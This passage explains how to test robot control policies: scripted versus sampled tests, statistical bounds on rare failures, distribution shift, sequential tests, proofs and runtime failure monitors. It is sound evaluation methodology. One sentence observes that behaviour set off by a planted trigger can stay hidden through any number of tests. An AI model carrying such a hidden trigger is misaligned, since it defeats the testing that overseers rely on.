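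Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5, when asked for a different object in the same scene, mostly went to where that object had stood in training. Both results could hold, although they seem to conflict. If every requested item in the grocery scenes stood in about the same place during training, an arm that goes to the milk's old place will pick up the ketchup that now stands there. Moving the ketchup as well as changing the instruction would help to distinguish the explanations.

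Jiang and colleagues also replaced whole instructions with random sentences, and π0.5's success fell from 98.0% to 11.7% in a group of tasks that differ mainly in their goals. Someone who ran only that test could wrongly conclude that the policy follows its instructions, since nonsense stops it working. Looking inside the network could also mislead, because a simple classifier could recover the requested item from the policy's activations with almost perfect accuracy, even though the arm usually reached for a different item.

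Whether sampling would have found this problem depends on the task distribution. If the distribution always pairs each scene with its usual instruction, every sampled run will look fine, however many the engineer draws. If it draws the scene and the requested item independently, the first few runs will probably reveal the problem. But someone has to think of drawing them independently, just as someone has to think of writing the scripted test.

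### Which finds more for the same effort?

The largest of the early studies with generated scenes is Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *VLATest*. They objected that developers were testing these policies on a few hand-made scenes, and wrote a program that generates scenes in four steps:

1. Pick the objects the robot has to handle, and give each a random position and orientation. A hand-written list rules out impossible combinations, such as putting an apple inside a drinks can.
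2. Add other objects that the robot should leave alone.
3. Change the brightness of the light.
4. Move and turn the camera slightly, keeping the scene in view.

The last three steps are optional, so a tester can vary one thing at a time. Wang and colleagues generated 18,604 scenes to test seven policies on four kinds of task. All the policies performed poorly, and they did worse with more clutter, different light, a moved camera or unfamiliar objects. The policies date from 2022 to 2024, so these findings are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers also didn't run a hand-written suite alongside the generator, so we can't tell from the study how many of these weaknesses a good suite would have caught.

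The study used 78,604 simulated runs and more than 580 hours of GPU time, or about 27 seconds per run. On a real arm, at one minute per run, the same number of runs would take nearly eight weeks without a break, while a scripted list of 100 cases would take under two hours.

Later generators spend their runs more selectively. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, begin by choosing scenes that are as different as possible from the ones already tested. After seeing both successes and failures, their program trains a small model to predict failure from the objects and their positions. In one version it then scores each candidate scene by

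$$\text{score}=\alpha\,p_{\text{fail}}+(1-\alpha)\,d,$$

where $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the predicted chance of failure and $d$, between 0 and 1, is the distance from the nearest scene already tested. The weight $\alpha$ rises from near 0 to 0.85 as testing goes on, so the program explores first and concentrates on likely failures later. On a simple task, picking up one of seven objects, this approach reduced the measured success rate of GR00T-N1.6 from 64.4% to 34.7%. The policy was the same in both cases, and the program had merely found more of the scenes in which it fails.

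Kanwal and colleagues compared their generator with random scenes and with scenes chosen only for variety. *VLAMotor* (2026) compared its own generator, run on 100 tests for each pairing of task and policy, with VLATest. Both studies compared one generator with another. No published experiment seems to give a sampler and a hand-written suite the same budget on the same policy and count the distinct problems each finds.

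A rough calculation shows what the choice between sampled examples and scripted tests depends on. If a fault appears in 1% of ordinary tasks, an engineer who runs 100 of them at random has a 63% chance of seeing it. Writing 100 tests is better only if the chance that at least one of them triggers the fault is above 63%. For a fault that appears in one task in 10,000, 100 random tasks have only a 1% chance of revealing it, so scripted tests are better even if the engineer has only modest foresight. Posterior sampling and failure search can make sampling the better choice again, but only if the behaviour function or the definition of failure responds to the fault.

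A fair experiment would therefore need both common and rare faults, including some that the test writers had no reason to expect. It should count working hours as well as runs, because writing 100 good tests and reading 100 sampled trajectories both take time.

| | Scripted suite | Sampled examples |
|---|---|---|
| What it finds | Known dangers, however rare, and old faults that come back | Faults nobody listed, if the task distribution includes them and a measure or a viewer picks them up |
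| Cost | Expert time for every test, but few runs | Less writing, but often thousands of runs, and then time to study them |
| Repeatability | Good in simulation; on hardware someone has to match the starting conditions | A new draw gives new tasks; an exact repeat needs the saved task and random numbers |
| Comparability | Direct, since every version meets the same tasks | Needs the same distribution and measure for every version; a saved sample compares directly |
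| Use as evidence | Shows that a stated requirement held in stated cases, but loses value if developers train on them | Ordinary samples estimate how often a behaviour occurs; selected examples show only that it can |

### Turning a sampled failure into a test

An engineer can use sampling to discover faults and a scripted suite to stop them from coming back. Suppose that in a sampled run in dim light, the robot brings the cup within 0.8 cm of the laptop on a desk that also holds a lamp and a notebook.

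1. She saves the task, the random numbers, and the versions of the policy and simulator. Recorded camera images are not enough. Hangl and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to test low-level robot software by storing the messages between its components and feeding them back in. With the cup arm, a repaired policy would move differently, and the old images would no longer match what its camera should see.

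2. She reruns the task with 20 different seeds, if the policy or the physics is random. If the cup comes too close in 19 runs, the layout is probably responsible. If it does so in two, she has a fault that depends heavily on chance, and a single rerun would usually miss it.

3. She simplifies the task by removing one thing at a time and keeping each removal that leaves the behaviour in place. Without the lamp the gap is 0.9 cm, so the lamp can go. Normal lighting makes no difference either. But without the notebook the gap grows to 6 cm, so the notebook goes back, and she has learned something about the cause. After each removal she should watch the run, because a simpler scene can produce a similar gap for another reason. She also keeps the original layout, since the simplified one may never occur on a real desk.

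4. She fixes the seeds and writes the pass condition before anyone repairs the policy. "The cup stays at least 3 cm from the laptop" is not enough, because an arm that never moves would pass. The test should also require the cup to reach the mark in time. For a random policy the condition has to be a rate, such as at least 19 passes in 20 seeds.

5. She runs the finished test on the old policy, which should fail it, and on some policy that behaves well in this layout, such as the wide one. If no policy can pass, the layout may be impossible. Then she adds the test to the suite, with a note of where it came from and how often the behaviour appeared in ordinary runs.

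6. After the repair, she runs the suite and also draws a fresh sample from the same task distribution. The fresh tasks should stay out of the training data, and so should the suite.

The last step helps her catch a repair that is too narrow. Suppose the close pass occurred in 10% of ordinary tasks, and someone tries to fix it by adding demonstrations of that one layout to the training data. The new policy may pass the test with all 20 seeds, which would suggest that the problem was fixed, but still make close passes in 9% of fresh tasks.

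The suite's pass rate also doesn't estimate how well the arm will do at work, since she built the suite largely from the arm's past failures. The suite will grow, and with 200 tests, 20 seeds each and 30 seconds a run, one full pass takes about 33 hours on a single simulator. She can run a small part after every change and the whole suite before a release, and merge tests whose failures turn out to have the same cause. She shouldn't drop a test merely because the policy has passed it for a year, because the next round of training could bring the fault back.

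## What a sample can and cannot rule out

Suppose the engineer has repaired the cup arm. She draws 300 fresh tasks from her task distribution and runs the new policy on them, and the cup never touches the laptop. These runs put a likely upper limit on how often the cup will touch the laptop, but they can't prove that it never will.

### What a clean record shows

Let $p$ be the share of tasks in which the arm hits the laptop. If the runs are independent, the probability that all $n$ of them are clean is $(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is large, a clean record would take a lot of luck. Engineers usually draw the line at a 5% chance, and solving for the rate at that line gives an upper bound:

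$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 clean runs, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the arm hits the laptop in at most 0.99% of tasks. The 95% describes the method, meaning that if the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty samples of 300 runs would be clean.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the rate (95% confidence) | Chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs | Time at 30 seconds a run |
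|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 2% | 10 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5% | 25 minutes |
| 100 | 2.95% | 10% | 50 minutes |
| 300 | 0.99% | 26% | 2.5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% | 25 hours |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | almost 100% | 2.9 years |

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the same formula, with values for 20 and 50 runs, which are common sizes for tests on real robots. A robot that passes every run could still fail as often as one run in seven if the test had 20 runs, or one in seventeen if it had 50.

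Even 300 runs are weak evidence about rare accidents. If the arm hits the laptop once in 1,000 deliveries, 300 runs have only a 26% chance of including a collision. At that rate, a customer who orders 20 coffees a day would see a collision about every seven weeks.

A clean record doesn't show that the behaviour can happen at all, either. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when a sample of a language model's answers contains no harmful ones, the lower bound on the rate of harmful answers is zero. The 300 runs are compatible with an arm that never hits the laptop and with one that hits it once in 200 tasks, which would produce a clean record 22% of the time.

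When some runs fail, *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which extends the same reasoning by finding the failure rate at which $k$ or fewer failures in $n$ runs would have only a 5% chance. The usual shortcut, which adds a margin based on the normal curve to the measured rate, is unsafe when failures are rare. If the sample contains no failures, the margin is zero, so even a single successful run would put the upper bound on the failure rate at zero.

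The two original cup policies each passed 96 of 100 tasks, and the engineer's specification required 95%. At 95% confidence, the exact upper bound on their failure rate is 8.9%, so she couldn't be confident that either policy met the requirement. She would have needed about 180 runs with four failures, or 59 with none, to show that a policy met it. At 90% confidence, the formula in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) requires only 45 runs without a failure, so an engineer comparing published bounds should check which confidence level each one uses.

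She can learn more from a clean record by looking at the gaps. If the smallest gap in the 300 runs was 2.1 cm, she can say with 95% confidence that the arm goes closer than 2.1 cm in at most 0.99% of tasks, even though she didn't choose that limit beforehand. This bound doesn't limit how much closer the arm goes in those tasks.

All these bounds require independent runs. GS and colleagues draw a new starting state and new noise for every run and reset the simulator between runs. *Physical AI* warns that trials on a real robot may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or one long session. If the engineer ran 30 layouts ten times each, and the layout alone decided the outcome, she would have only 30 independent observations, and her bound would be 9.5% instead of 0.99%.

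### Checking many behaviours, or many policies

Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, and these chances add up when she checks several behaviours. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among them. With 20 behaviours each one gets 0.25%, and the bound after 300 clean runs becomes

$$1-0.0025^{1/300}\approx 2.0\%.$$

She needs this correction if some of the 20 behaviours appear and she wants to give a bound for each of the others. If none of them appears, she can get a tighter bound by treating "at least one of the 20" as a single behaviour. It occurred in 0 of 300 runs, so its rate is at most 0.99%, and no behaviour on the list can be more common than that. This bound holds only if she wrote the list before she saw the runs.

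GS and colleagues combine requirements in a similar way. They count a run as a failure if it misses its goal or exceeds its safety limit, so a policy cannot appear safe just by giving up early.

Testing many policies creates the same problem. Suppose an engineer keeps training new policies until one completes 300 runs without a failure, and every policy she trains has a true failure rate of 1%. Each policy has a 4.9% chance of passing, so there is a 63% chance that at least one passes within 20 attempts. She should test the policy that passes on a fresh sample before she quotes a bound on its failure rate.

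### Why selected examples cannot be counted

In the earlier posterior sample of the cup arm, 92% of the runs came within 3 cm of the laptop, compared with 10% of ordinary runs. The 92% reflects how the sampler chose the tasks. The sample's clean runs are also hard to interpret, because the formula for $p_{\max}$ assumes that tasks are drawn as often as they occur in use.

Importance sampling can sometimes recover the ordinary rate. If $p(t)$ is the probability of task $t$ in ordinary use and $q(t)$ is the probability with which the tester drew it, the estimated rate of behaviour $B$ is

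$$\hat P(B)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb 1[B\text{ occurs in run }i]\;\frac{p(t_i)}{q(t_i)}.$$

If an inspector draws a task ten times too often, she gives each result a tenth of the usual weight. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) explains that this method is useful because failures may hardly ever occur in ordinary sampling, and the reweighted estimate is still correct on average.

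Suppose the mark is behind the laptop's screen in 1% of deliveries, and the engineer suspects these are the dangerous ones. She runs 1,000 tasks, 500 of them with the mark behind the screen. The arm hits the laptop in 100 of those 500 and in none of the others. Each behind-the-screen run has a weight of $0.01/0.5=0.02$, so the estimated collision rate is $100\times0.02/1000=0.2\%$, rather than the 10% given by an unweighted count. A thousand ordinary runs would have produced about two collisions, too few for a good estimate.

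The method fails when the tester rarely draws tasks that account for many of the failures. Say she puts the mark behind the screen in 999 of the 1,000 runs, and the arm also hits the laptop in 0.5% of all other deliveries. The true rate is then about 0.7%. Her one remaining run will almost certainly be clean, and she will again estimate 0.2%. Her data will contain plenty of collisions and no sign that the estimate is wrong. If that one run does end in a collision, its weight of 990 raises the estimate to about 99%.

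Posterior samples are easy to reweight to estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary runs. The sampler draws a task with probability $q=pw/Z$, where $p$ is the task's ordinary probability, $w$ is the behaviour weight, and $Z$ is the average of $w$ over ordinary runs, which can be estimated from pilot runs. Each sample therefore gets the weight $p/q=Z/w$. In the cup example, $w=e^{-g^2/6}$, where $g$ is the gap in centimetres, and $Z$ is about 0.072. About 23% of the sampled runs have gaps below half a centimetre. Since $w$ is close to 1 for these runs, the ordinary rate of such passes is about $0.23\times0.072\approx1.7\%$.

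She can't use the same sample to estimate how often the arm knocks over a lamp while the cup is 15 cm from the laptop. Such a run has a behaviour weight of about $5\times10^{-17}$, so the sampler will never return one. The estimate for close passes is also too low if the Markov chain has missed a whole group of layouts. Many failure searches have no weights, because nobody knows how likely the search is to try a given task.

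### When the tasks in use are different

A bound from testing applies to the task distribution that the engineer tested on. If the arm later meets a different mix of tasks, she can carry the bound over only if she can limit how different the mix is. Suppose no task is more than five times as likely in use as in testing. Then

$$P_{\text{use}}(B)=\sum_t p_{\text{use}}(t)\,P(B\mid t)\ \le\ 5\sum_t p_{\text{test}}(t)\,P(B\mid t)=5\,P_{\text{test}}(B),$$

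and a 1% bound becomes 5%. In the worst case, the tasks that become five times as common are exactly the ones in which the arm hits the laptop.

Modest differences between testing and use can multiply to more than a factor of five. If dim light, left-handed customers, large laptops, crowded desks and tall cups are each 1.4 times as common in use as in testing, and are independent, then a task with all five is 5.4 times as common in use. If the engineer has records from customers, she can reweight her runs to match them instead of assuming the worst case.

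For tasks that testing could never draw, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound. If no test included a glass desk and 2% of customers have one, the arm could fail every time for those customers, and the overall bound rises from 5% to 7%. Likewise, a behaviour set off by a rare or deliberately planted trigger can stay hidden through any number of tests if none of them includes the trigger.

Khor and Weng measure the difference between distributions another way. They take the states that a robot visited in simulation and look for the least favourable reweighting $\rho$ of the simulated distribution $q$, subject to a limit $k$ on how far it strays:

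$$\max_\rho\ \sum_s \psi(s)\rho(s)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_s\left(\frac{\rho(s)^2}{q(s)}-\rho(s)\right)\le k,$$

where $\psi(s)$ is 1 if state $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, and the $\rho(s)$ add up to 1. The limit on the right also limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If failures have probability $\epsilon$ in simulation, the worst case works out at $\epsilon+\sqrt{k\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}$. For $\epsilon=1\%$ this is 4.1% with $k=0.1$ and 10.9% with $k=1$, so small failure rates are very sensitive to a shift.

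We can't determine $k$ from the simulation, and the reweighting can't include a state that the simulation never reached. Khor and Weng use the worst case mainly to predict which of several walking policies will do best on a real robot. They argue that it ranks policies at least as well as the plain simulated average, but their proof assumes that moving to the worst case reduces the variance of $\psi$. When failures are rare, the variance increases instead. Raising the failure rate from 1% to 4.1%, for example, makes it about four times as large. The worst case is still useful as a caution, but the proof doesn't show that it is a better predictor when failures are rare.

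### Behaviour nobody measured, and policies that change

A bound also applies only to the behaviour the engineer measured. If she recorded only whether the cup touched the laptop, 300 runs without contact give her no bound on how often the coffee spills. She can calculate other measures from the saved trajectories, but if the simulator treated the cup as a solid block, she can't tell from them whether coffee would have spilled.

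If a fallible judge checks the runs, the bound on the failure rate has to allow for the failures it misses. Suppose a video judge catches 77% of failures and flags none of the 300 runs. Then, at 95% confidence, the rate of flagged failures is at most 0.99%, and the rate of all failures is at most $0.99/0.77\approx1.3\%$. This assumes that the judge catches failures as often in these videos as in the ones used to measure the 77%.

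The bound doesn't apply to a retrained policy, because the new policy is a different function from tasks to movements and the earlier runs didn't test it. If the two policies behave differently in at most 1% of tasks, the new policy's failure rate is at most one percentage point above the old one's. But to show that they differ this rarely, the engineer needs about 300 runs of the new policy, and she could use those runs to test it directly. Reusing the old result saves work only if the update can't affect most tasks, for instance because it changes a program that runs only when the mark is behind the screen.

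Conditions around the policy can also change while the policy stays the same. Kress-Gazit and colleagues' shirt-folding policy succeeded in none of its 8 runs after the lab was reorganised. A worn gripper or a knocked camera could do the same to the cup arm. The engineer should therefore record the policy version, hardware and date with each bound, and repeat a small sample at intervals. Thirty runs would almost certainly reveal a collapse like the shirt-folding policy's, but could easily miss a small rise in the failure rate.

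### Saving trials

Better statistics can get more out of each run when comparing policies. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, far more than most robot studies run. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) warn that an engineer whose 50 trials don't settle the question can't simply add 20 more and repeat an ordinary test, because each repeat raises the chance of mistaking luck for a real difference.

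A sequential test lets her look after every pair of runs without that penalty. The one in the 2025 paper, STEP, uses plain success and failure, and needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the approach to finer scores, such as the share of subtasks completed. Their test, N-SCORE, starts with an evidence value of $X_0=1$ and updates it after each pair of runs:

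$$X_{n+1}=X_n\big(1+\xi\,(r_1-r_0)\big),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the scores of the new and the old policy, between 0 and 1, and $\xi$ determines how strongly each pair counts. If the new policy is no better on average, $X$ has no tendency to grow, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The engineer can therefore stop and declare the new policy better as soon as $X$ reaches 20. With $\xi=0.5$ and a lead of 0.4 in every pair, she gets there after 17 pairs.

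The comparison used recorded trials of two policies on five simulated and five real tasks. In simulation, a fixed plan would have used 2,000 runs. STEP, using only success or failure, needed 1,280, and N-SCORE, using partial credit, needed 598. On the real robot, the fixed plan had 500 runs, STEP needed 376, and N-SCORE needed 286. An older method given the same partial-credit scores needed only 260, so the finer scores seem to matter more than the new test does on the real robot. One or two of the five tasks in each set remained undecided when the trials ran out.

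None of this reduces the number of runs needed to show that a failure is rare. Stopping early saves runs when a policy is bad, because failures soon appear, but she still needs about $3/p$ clean runs to show that a good policy's failure rate is below $p$. Finer scores can alert her to near misses before there is an accident. But to estimate the probability of a gap of zero from 300 measured gaps, she has to assume the shape of the distribution where she has no data.

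Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones can also save trials. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) run a small set of tasks both on the robot and in the simulator, then correct the simulated average by the average difference in those pairs. If the simulated cup arm succeeds in 90% of 1,000 tasks, and the real arm's success rate is 6 percentage points lower than the simulator's in 60 paired tasks, the estimate for the real arm is 84%.

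They tested it with 60 paired trials of a pick-and-place policy. Adding 700 simulated trials narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the policy's average score from 0.187 to 0.16, a precision that would otherwise have required about a third more real trials. For a version of π0, the simulations replaced about a fifth of the real trials. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72 in the first case and 0.59 in the second. In a third case it was about zero, and the simulations didn't help.

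More simulation narrows the interval only up to a point, because the average difference is still estimated from 60 pairs. For rare failures, extra runs stop helping early. Even if the simulator and the real arm agreed in all 60 pairs, the real arm could still fail where the simulator succeeds in up to 4.9% of tasks, by the same formula as before. A million simulated runs without a failure wouldn't bring the bound on real failures below that.

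### Proofs

Formal verification can cover tasks that nobody has run. Wan and colleagues describe two main kinds for robot motion. An invariance certificate is a mathematical function that proves a robot starting inside a safe region will stay there, for every trajectory its dynamics model can produce. A reachability check calculates all the states the robot could reach while following a planned movement and tests whether any overlap an obstacle.

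In one reachability method, every planned movement ends with the robot braking to a stop. If no new plan passes the check, the robot finishes the last verified one and stops. This would suit the cup arm, because a filter could check each movement the neural network proposes and block the unsafe ones, without the engineer having to prove anything about the network. But the calculation is conservative, so the filter may also reject safe movements, and an arm that has to pass between a laptop and a lamp might often fail to move.

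Sampling can also be combined with proof. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of at most one in a billion by sampling alone takes roughly three billion clean runs of a program. If a proof rules out failure on all inputs except a region $R$ of probability $w$, only $R$ needs sampling, and the overall failure rate is $w\,p_R$, where $p_R$ is the failure rate within $R$. If a proof covered 99% of the cup arm's tasks and the engineer ran 300 clean tasks from the remaining 1%, her bound on the overall failure rate would fall from 0.99% to about 0.01%. This hundredfold improvement depends on the unproven tasks also making up 1% of the tasks at the desks where the arm will work.

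Like other formal checks, a proof depends on its premises, including the camera's estimate of where the laptop is. Wan and colleagues cite a method that bounds the error of a learned perception system, but the bound holds only with high probability and only near the system's training data. They also note that when a neural network approximates a safety certificate, the guarantee doesn't hold unless someone separately verifies the network, and that the experiments in one prominent paper did not include this verification.

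### Monitors

A runtime monitor watches the robot while it works and raises an alarm when the robot seems about to fail. It could catch some failures that were too rare to show up in testing. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, develops monitors that look for inconsistent behaviour and stalled progress, without needing examples of failure to learn from.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called FIPER. Over a short window of time, it checks whether the camera images are unlike those in successful runs and whether the policy's next movements vary widely when it is sampled repeatedly. FIPER raises an alarm only if both signs are strong, since robots often cope with unfamiliar scenes. Römer and colleagues set its thresholds with 50 successful runs for each simulated task and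 10 for each real one.

Over three simulated and two real tasks, FIPER caught 91% of failures, on average after about 30% of the time allowed for the task. It also raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. If the cup arm fails in 1% of deliveries, a monitor with these rates would catch about 9 of the 10 failures in 1,000 deliveries but interrupt about 350 good ones, so most customers would switch it off. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 16% of successful runs, but FIPER then caught only 72% of failures.

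FIPER's guarantee limits how often a successful run under familiar conditions sets off a false alarm. It doesn't limit missed failures, because that would require examples of failures. The guarantee covers the stricter type of threshold, but not the type that produced the 91%.

This sort of monitor would probably not flag the close policy. The policy's close passes happen in familiar scenes and count as successes, so they would be among the runs used to set the thresholds.

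For a behaviour she already knows about, the engineer can monitor the relevant measure directly. Wan and colleagues describe monitors that predict the robot's next states and add a safety margin based on the predictor's past errors. If the predicted gap is 5 cm and 95% of past errors were below 1.5 cm, the real gap will be at least 3.5 cm in about 95% of cases. The arm can slow down whenever this lower bound drops below her limit. But the 95% holds only while new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, so she would have to recalibrate the monitor after moving the camera or retraining the policy.
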